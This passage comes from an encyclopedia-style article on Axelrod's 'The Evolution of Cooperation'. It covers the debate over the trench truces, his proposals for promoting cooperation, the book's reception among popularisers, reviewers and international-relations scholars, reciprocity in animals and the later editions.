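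Axelrod's premise gives him a partial reply. He treats battalions as the players and expects the gain to come in a later battle, so a battalion might accept some danger to its snipers in order to face a weaker enemy then. But the man who fires takes most of the immediate risk, while the whole battalion shares the benefit, so he may still prefer not to fire. The benefit may also disappear before the battle, because the enemy replaces its losses and either battalion may have moved elsewhere.

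Ashworth's evidence does not clearly settle the matter. The passage Gowa quotes goes on to describe fire passing "reciprocally between the trenches". It therefore supports R > P, which Axelrod also accepts, but does not show whether a unit could gain by firing at an enemy who was holding back. The sparing of the supply road fits Axelrod's account better. British gunners could have shelled the road at little immediate risk, and the soldier said they spared it because of what the Germans would do afterwards. The snipers' displays also suggest that each side thought the other might be tempted to attack. However, the temptation could have come from orders or hatred of the enemy rather than hope of an easier battle later.

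The disagreement depends partly on what counts as one move. If the enemy's return fire belongs to the same move as the first shot, shooting first is immediately dangerous, as Gelman argues. If the return fire belongs to the next move, it is the retaliation that Axelrod's theory requires. Gelman's objection is strongest when the enemy is already shooting to kill, because staying under cover may be safer than firing back. If so, S is greater than P, and if T is still greater than R, the game is Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome. Axelrod's results for the Prisoner's Dilemma do not automatically apply to Chicken.

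Payoffs also differed between units. Northcott and Alexandrova report that truces occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units, and that elite units had different attitudes and incentives. Some elite units may have preferred fighting to a truce, in which case repetition would not have made them cooperate. Axelrod cites Ashworth's estimate in a note that live and let live occurred in about a third of British tours in the trenches, while Northcott and Alexandrova cite about a quarter from the same pages. By either figure, most tours had no truce, although the trenches kept those units in place too. Axelrod applies his model to the "quiet sectors", which selects places where cooperation had already succeeded and leaves open why it failed elsewhere.

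Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the Prisoner's Dilemma adds nothing to Ashworth's explanation. They note that soldiers already understood reciprocity, and that Ashworth also explains why some truces never began and why others broke down, for example when one side tunnelled under the other's trenches. They also object that breaches were common, whereas two TIT FOR TAT players would never defect. This last objection is weaker, because even two such players will start retaliating against each other if one defects by mistake. The trenches are good evidence that enemies can sustain cooperation through reciprocity, but poor evidence that those enemies were in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

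### Five proposals for reformers

The raids ended cooperation by changing the soldiers' situation, even though most of them would have preferred to keep the peace. In his seventh chapter, Axelrod makes five proposals for how a reformer could change a situation to promote cooperation.

A reformer can enlarge the shadow of the future by making a relationship last longer or its meetings more frequent. Axelrod shows that when w is only 0.3, always cooperating is the worst of three responses to TIT FOR TAT. It earns 4.3 points, while always defecting earns 5.4 and alternating between the two earns 5.5. (Axelrod gives 6.2 for alternating, a slip that does not affect his conclusion.)

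More frequent meetings help because w is the value of the next move relative to the current one, so it rises when the moves are closer together. Suppose two countries negotiate every two years and value a gain two years away at half as much as the same gain today. Then w is 0.5, below the 2/3 that TIT FOR TAT needs to be stable. If they meet every year, w rises to about 0.71, which is enough. They can divide the same business into smaller stages without changing the threshold, which depends on the relative sizes of the payoffs and not on how much is at stake in each meeting. Axelrod's example is Henry Kissinger's arrangement for Israel to withdraw from the Sinai in stages after the 1973 war, coordinated with Egyptian steps towards normal relations. If either side failed to do its part, the other could hold back at the next stage.

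Axelrod also warns against trying to bankrupt a rival power, because a country that expects to be ruined has little future to protect. He cites Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which followed severe American economic sanctions.

**Change the payoffs.** Governments do this when they punish people for evading taxes or breaking contracts. The penalty does not have to be large enough to remove the dilemma. Suppose that anyone who defects against a cooperator loses one point, so that T falls from 5 to 4. The two fractions in the stability condition become

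(T − R)/(T − P) = (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

(T − R)/(R − S) = (4 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

The w that TIT FOR TAT needs therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A player still gets one point more by defecting in any single meeting, whatever the other does, but a much shorter future is now enough to outweigh that gain. TIT FOR TAT is then stable only in Axelrod's sense, which does not rule out the cycles that García and van Veelen found.

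Compensating the victim of a defection can make cooperation harder to sustain. In a note, Axelrod lists raising S, the victim's payoff, among the ways to reduce the conflict of interest between the players. But if S rises from 0 to 0.5 while the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold for TIT FOR TAT rises from 2/3 to 0.8. A player who alternates between defection and cooperation also receives the higher S each time TIT FOR TAT retaliates, so exploitation becomes more rewarding.

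Axelrod recommends **teaching people to care about each other**, which parents and schools already put great effort into. In the model, caring changes the payoffs. If both players value the other's points a fifth as much as their own, mutual cooperation is worth 3.6 to each, and the sucker's payoff rises to 1 because the victim takes some pleasure in the other's gain. The temptation stays at 5 because the victim scores nothing. TIT FOR TAT is then stable when w is at least about 0.54. But selfish people can take advantage of those who care. Axelrod mentions spoiled children, who expect consideration from others and give none. He suggests being generous to everyone at first and afterwards only to those who show similar feelings, which brings him back to reciprocity.

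**Teaching reciprocity.** The Golden Rule seems to recommend always cooperating, since you would like others to cooperate with you. Axelrod objects that this rewards exploiters and leaves other people to deal with them. Reciprocating makes exploitation less profitable, which also protects strangers, so you have a selfish reason to teach it even to people you don't know. Reciprocity can also lead to feuds, and Axelrod cites some between families in Albania and the Middle East that have lasted decades. Here too he favours a slightly milder reply, "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat".

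Axelrod recommends improving recognition, because players cannot reciprocate unless they know whom they are dealing with and what the other did last time. Birds can tell several neighbours apart by their songs, so they can have a different relationship with each. Governments that wanted to ban nuclear tests had trouble telling what other countries had done, because they could not reliably distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. Axelrod reports that seismologists had largely solved this problem by the early 1980s.

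These proposals follow from the model, and the examples illustrate how they might work but do not test whether they do. For instance, the Sinai withdrawal shows that negotiators use small steps, but not that a single large withdrawal would have failed.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Axelrod usually takes the players' point of view, from which mutual cooperation is good, but he warns that other people may want to prevent it. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, the police question two accomplices separately, and each can defect by confessing. Society benefits if both confess. Criminal gangs punish informers, an effective way of changing the payoffs.

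Because firms can fix prices without secret meetings, Axelrod thinks antitrust authorities should look less for such meetings and more for the conditions that make collusion easy. His example is the American practice of having two companies compete to develop a military aircraft. Some manufacturers specialised in Air Force planes and others in Navy planes, so the same firms tended to face each other repeatedly and could learn to compete less hard. He recommends reducing this specialisation or offsetting its effects, so that any two firms face each other less often. The same reasoning applies to corruption, since an inspector who expects to visit the same factory for years has more to gain from a lasting arrangement with its owner than one who will visit only once.

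Cooperation can also hurt the people it leaves out. Axelrod imagines a town of eighty Greens and twenty Blues who meet each other equally often. Everyone plays TIT FOR TAT with their own group and always defects against the other. Nobody can do better by changing alone, so the division can last even if the two groups differ only in their labels. Both groups lose by it, but the minority loses more. With the usual payoffs, a Green averages about 2.6 points a meeting and a Blue about 1.4, because most of a Blue's meetings are with Greens.

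The raids on the Western Front show how an outside authority can break up cooperation without separating the players. The same battalions still faced each other, so the shadow of the future was unchanged, but they could no longer answer restraint with restraint. Rotating the battalions had not ended the truces, because departing soldiers explained them to their replacements. An authority that rotates inspectors or reshuffles competing firms may fail to end cooperation for the same reason.

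## How the public and scholars received the book

Before he had a publisher, Axelrod sent a draft of the book to Douglas Hofstadter, a *Scientific American* columnist who had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter devoted his May 1983 column to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the tournaments, and introduced Axelrod to his own publisher, Martin Kessler of Basic Books. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) recalls Kessler warning that every equation halves the number of readers. Axelrod put the proofs of his propositions in an appendix.

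Axelrod had come across the truces on the Western Front in a book review in a sociology journal, and he used them to illustrate his theory. He did not expect them to convince anyone, because he had picked one event out of a huge number of possible ones. But many readers took the truces as compelling evidence that the theory applied to the real world. Gowa and Gelman later disputed the chapter about them.

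### Popularisers and peace campaigners

The biologist Richard Dawkins was the book's main champion in Britain and had his Oxford students write essays on it. In 1986 he presented a BBC film about Axelrod's work, *Nice Guys Finish First*, and gave the same title to a new chapter in the 1989 edition of his book *The Selfish Gene*. He also persuaded Penguin to publish Axelrod's book in Britain.

In a 2006 foreword to Axelrod's book, Dawkins recalls that after the film, businesspeople sought him out as an authority on niceness. The chairman of a chain of clothes shops gave him lunch to explain how nice the company was to its staff. Dawkins thought the chairman had slightly missed the point. Even a ruthless firm is nice in Axelrod's sense if it never defects first.

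A computer company asked Dawkins to run a day-long version of the game to bring its executives closer together. Everyone knew it would end at exactly four o'clock, and just before then the red team defected against the blue team. The executives needed counselling before they would work together again. Dawkins writes that Axelrod could have predicted this. But the argument about a known last round, strictly applied, implies defection from the start, and these players had cooperated for most of the day.

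Hofstadter later asked Axelrod whether kindness that comes from identifying with other people needed a different explanation. His example was a shop assistant, a stranger to him, who had once run out into the night to return a $20 bill he had left on the counter. Axelrod agreed that altruism between strangers is real and important, but his own question had been how cooperation could emerge even among players without altruism.

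Peace campaigners took up the book as soon as it appeared. In November 1984 Metta Spencer reviewed it in the Canadian *Peace Calendar*, using the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why two enemy nations without nuclear weapons might both arm even though neither wanted to. Leaving out nuclear weapons simplifies the example, because a country hit by a nuclear attack may be unable to reciprocate. Spencer thought the game was about building trust. Axelrod disagreed in a chapter he adapted from the book for the anti-war anthology *Breakthrough*, where he argued that cooperation depends less on trust than on how long the relationship will last.

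Axelrod advised the United States and the Soviet Union to respond to each other's small violations of arms agreements early and in moderation, because waiting would let violations pile up until only a dangerously large response was left. For the same reason, he thought an agreement could be stable only if each side could detect cheating early enough for retaliation to make it unprofitable. He also thought the two countries could restrain the arms race without a treaty, much as the soldiers in the trenches had limited the shooting.

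At a US–Soviet conference in 1988, Axelrod had two participants play the game in front of the audience, with a one-in-six chance that any move would be switched to its opposite. Catherine Kelleher, an American specialist in international security, defected on purpose at the start and cooperated on only three of the nine moves. Sergei Blagovolin, a Soviet expert on nuclear strategy, cooperated on five because he thought most of her defections were errors. He had expected Americans to be cooperative, and women especially. Kelleher said afterwards that she had counted on this.

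### The first reviews

The philosopher Ian Hacking reviewed the book at length in The New York Review of Books in June 1984. Other commentators were astonished that the simplest program had won both tournaments. Hacking was not, because he thought moral philosophers had been recommending something like it for several thousand years. Immanuel Kant, for example, told people to follow only rules they could want everyone to follow. Hacking argued that such a rule need not require cooperating with villains whatever they do, and could include punishing them just enough to make them stop.

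Hacking could find no Kantian reason to prefer TIT FOR TAT to TIT FOR TWO TATS, and he thought their results were similar too. But in the second tournament TIT FOR TAT came first and TIT FOR TWO TATS came twenty-fourth. Even if moral philosophers had already recommended reciprocity, they had not settled how quickly to retaliate.

Hacking was also uneasy about the game itself. He compared its vocabulary of suckers and invasions to locker-room talk and noted that all but one of the entrants were men. He borrowed a story from the psychologist Carol Gilligan in which a girl wants to play next-door neighbours and a boy wants to play pirates, so she suggests that he be the pirate who lives next door. Hacking concluded that people need to change the game more often than they need the best strategy for it. Axelrod's seventh chapter proposes ways to change the game, but Hacking's review does not discuss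 them.

Libertarians also had reason to welcome a theory of cooperation without government. Jane Orient (1984), a doctor who reviewed the book for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, thought Axelrod had given Adam Smith's "invisible hand" a solid theoretical basis without seeming to notice. But Axelrod's theory and Smith's idea match imperfectly. In a competitive market, customers benefit because rival sellers fail to cooperate on prices, and Axelrod's theory also explains how those sellers might learn to collude.

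The philosopher Eric Mack, writing in *Reason*, admired the book but thought Axelrod had overlooked earlier schools of thought about order without authority, above all the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also regretted that the book did not discuss how merchants at medieval fairs policed themselves. Mack thought Axelrod was wrong about unilateral free trade, too. He did not elaborate, but the point could affect the book's opening example, because two countries are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each gains by dropping its own trade barriers whatever the other does.

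Roger Arnold, in the *Review of Austrian Economics*, called the book "a mixed bag". He praised the account of the tournaments but found Axelrod muddled about government. Axelrod shows that people can sometimes cooperate without coercion, then recommends taxes to pay for schools and roads without explaining how to tell which problems need a government. The criticism is fair, since the book begins by asking when people can cooperate without one.

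Axelrod's model covers only two players at a time. If one of a thousand taxpayers stops contributing to a road, the others cannot retaliate by doing the same without damaging the road for everybody. Axelrod took up larger groups in a 1986 article on norms. In his simulations, players could punish those who exploited the group and also those who failed to punish exploiters. He found that this second kind of punishment, which he called a metanorm, could sustain a norm.

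The economist Paul Milgrom (1984) reviewed the book in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, and Levin (1986) reviewed it in the anthropology journal *Culture*. Levin was surprised that a book about a contest between computer programs could be so lively. He thought anthropologists could compare their observations with Axelrod's patterns of interaction, although he found the patterns lacking in content. He also found the biology chapter unconvincing.

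### The citations and the "tit-for-tat bubble"

By 1988 Axelrod and his colleague Douglas Dion could list more than 250 works that the book had more or less directly inspired. By November 1992, other authors had cited the book more than 695 times and the 1981 article on biology more than 320 times, according to Axelrod's commentary *How to Promote Cooperation*. He thought the work was popular because it was easy to understand, applied to many fields and gave people a "hardheaded" reason to cooperate. By 2000 the book was gaining over 300 citations a year, and by 2011 it had roughly 5,000.

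Many of those citations came from critics. Binmore complained that science writers kept inflating a "tit-for-tat bubble" long after game theorists had objected. He cited, among other examples, *Dark Nature* (1995), where Lyall Watson wrote that TIT FOR TAT was the only strategy known to be stable against every rival. Axelrod had not claimed this, since he had shown that ALL D is stable too.

Binmore also thought TIT FOR TAT had done less well in Axelrod's simulated later rounds than its reputation suggests. When the economist Linster repeated the simulation, TIT FOR TAT was the most common strategy at the end, but it made up only a little more than a sixth of the population. Linster then varied how common each of the 63 programs was at the start, and TIT FOR TAT finished as the most common in only about a quarter of cases. When he started instead with all the simplest strategies, the strategy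 of permanent retaliation usually grew to more than half the population. That result counts against Axelrod's advice to be forgiving, at least where nobody makes mistakes.

Other scholars questioned how much anyone could learn from such simulations. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold argues that they can at best prove that something is possible, and that hardly any of the models in Axelrod's tradition have applied to real cases. Hoffmann (2000) is kinder in *Twenty Years on*. He finds Axelrod's results somewhat sensitive to their assumptions but values the general framework for studying what promotes cooperation. Although a proof of possibility is enough to answer someone who thinks that egoists can never cooperate without a state, it is a weak basis for advising a government on how to treat a rival.

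### Do states care who gains more?

Scholars of international relations had an obvious use for a theory of cooperation without central authority, since no government stands above states. In 1985 the journal *World Politics* devoted an issue to the subject, with studies of arms races, trade wars and the failure of cooperation in 1914. In the concluding article, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) attribute much of the variation in cooperation to three factors, which are the overlap in the parties' interests, the shadow of the future, and the number of players.

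Axelrod and Keohane also went beyond the book by arguing that the success of reciprocity depends partly on the institutions in which states negotiate and on links between issues. States bargain over several issues at once, and a deal on one may help or hinder a deal on another. Axelrod and Keohane also held that perceptions are often decisive, whereas in Axelrod's basic model both players always know what the other did.

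The political scientist Joseph Grieco objected in 1988 that states care about their partners' gains as well as their own. With no one to protect them, they worry that a partner who gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. In Grieco's view, a state may therefore have good reason to reject Axelrod's advice not to envy another player's score.

The book's payoffs can show how much this matters. Suppose a state loses a fifth of a point of satisfaction for each point it trails the other state and gains a fifth for each point it leads. The temptation to defect then rises from 5 to 6 and the sucker's payoff falls from 0 to −1, while the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay at 3 and 1. TIT FOR TAT now needs a w of at least 3/4 to be stable, up from 2/3, so cooperation is harder but still possible.

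Unequal bargains are a bigger problem. If mutual cooperation gives one state 3 points and the other 7, the first gains 2 points over mutual defection but ends up 4 points behind the other. If it counts each point of that gap as a loss of more than half a point, it will prefer mutual defection. Lengthening the shadow of the future cannot help, because the state no longer wants the cooperation that a long future would make possible.

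Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose a state gets 3 points from a bargain and its partner gets 7, while nine other rivals stay at 1. The ten rivals average 1.6 points, so a state that compares itself with that average is ahead, and the unequal bargain looks attractive. Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation when only two states are involved. The Cold War, which first drew Axelrod to the problem, was close to that case.

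The debate continued in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco complained there that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Both sides agreed that concern for relative gains can obstruct cooperation but disagreed about how often it does.

Axelrod cites political scientist Paul Huth's study of 58 attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate threat as evidence that reciprocity works between states. Defenders who matched the attacker's military preparations were 33 percent more likely to succeed than those who did less or more. This supports the advice to reciprocate, but governments chose their own responses, so those that matched an attacker may have differed in other ways from those that did not.

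### Reciprocity in animals

Axelrod wanted a biologist to help him apply his results to evolution, and he first asked Dawkins. Axelrod remembers Dawkins as an entrant in the tournament, but Dawkins says he never got round to sending a program. Dawkins suggested William Hamilton, who worked at the same university as Axelrod. Hamilton later wrote that he had both hoped and dreaded to meet a game theorist, as a naturalist might feel about meeting a first mountain lion.

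Hamilton had explained in 1964 why animals help their relatives, who share many of their genes. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that unrelated animals could also benefit by helping each other in turn. Hochberg's *Complexity in the Evolution of Cooperation* describes this as extending game theory to repeated encounters. Axelrod contributed the tournaments and basic ideas to his joint paper with Hamilton, who contributed the biological examples. The paper appeared in *Science* in 1981, won the journal's prize for the best paper of the year, and became, in revised form, the book's fifth chapter. Trivers wrote to Hamilton that his heart had soared when he read the paper.

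In the biological version, natural selection takes the place of choice, so a player does not need a brain. One of the chapter's more speculative examples concerns bacteria that are harmless in a healthy host but attack a sick one. The bacteria and a healthy host are likely to keep interacting for a long time, but once the host may die, the bacteria have little to lose by defecting. As with Pompey's deserting allies, the facts have other explanations. A sick host may be less able to keep the bacteria in check.

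Axelrod's favourite evidence is an experiment by Manfred Milinski on sticklebacks, small fish that approach a pike to judge how dangerous it is. Two fish that go together each run less than half the risk, because the pike has trouble choosing between targets. But a fish that hangs back can learn from its companion's fate while taking no risk. Milinski put a single stickleback near a dummy pike and used a mirror to give it an apparent companion, which either kept level or lagged a couple of inches behind. The stickleback usually went closer when the companion kept level.

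Axelrod calls this a strong hint of reciprocity, and the evidence supports little more than that. A fish that just liked to stay near others would behave much the same. To show that an animal plays something like TIT FOR TAT, a researcher needs evidence that it withholds help because its partner did, and that it would otherwise gain by cheating. A journalist once told Binmore that TIT FOR TAT was a scientific fact because badgers spend equal amounts of time grooming each other, but equal grooming does not show what either badger would do if the other stopped.

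In 1992 Axelrod wrote that researchers had tested his ideas in fish, birds, bats and monkeys. In 2023 he named the same four groups as evidence of reciprocity and cited an article applying his work to viruses and bacteria. He conceded in the memoir that later research has not confirmed all of Hamilton's proposed applications. The examples make it plausible that some animals return favours, but they fall well short of showing that many follow a rule as exact as TIT FOR TAT.

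### The later editions

By 2023 the book had appeared in twelve languages, including Arabic. A revised edition came out in December 2006 with a foreword by Richard Dawkins, updated from the one he wrote for Penguin's 1990 British paperback. Dawkins wrote that the world's leaders should be locked up with the book until they had read it. He also surveyed the research since 1984 and was struck by how little the book's basic conclusions needed to change.

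Dawkins was generous to the book, mentioning neither Boyd and Lorberbaum's challenge to its claims about stability nor TIT FOR TAT's weakness under noise. Axelrod published his work on noise separately and seems to have left the 1984 text largely unchanged.

One bookseller describes the updated edition as having an extensive new chapter on cancer cells and terrorist organisations. Axelrod did study cancer, but in his list of publications he mentions only the new foreword. Basic Books reissued the revised edition in May 2025 as a paperback, an e-book and an unabridged audiobook. The paperback has 272 pages, 16 more than the 1984 original, which leaves little room for a long new chapter.
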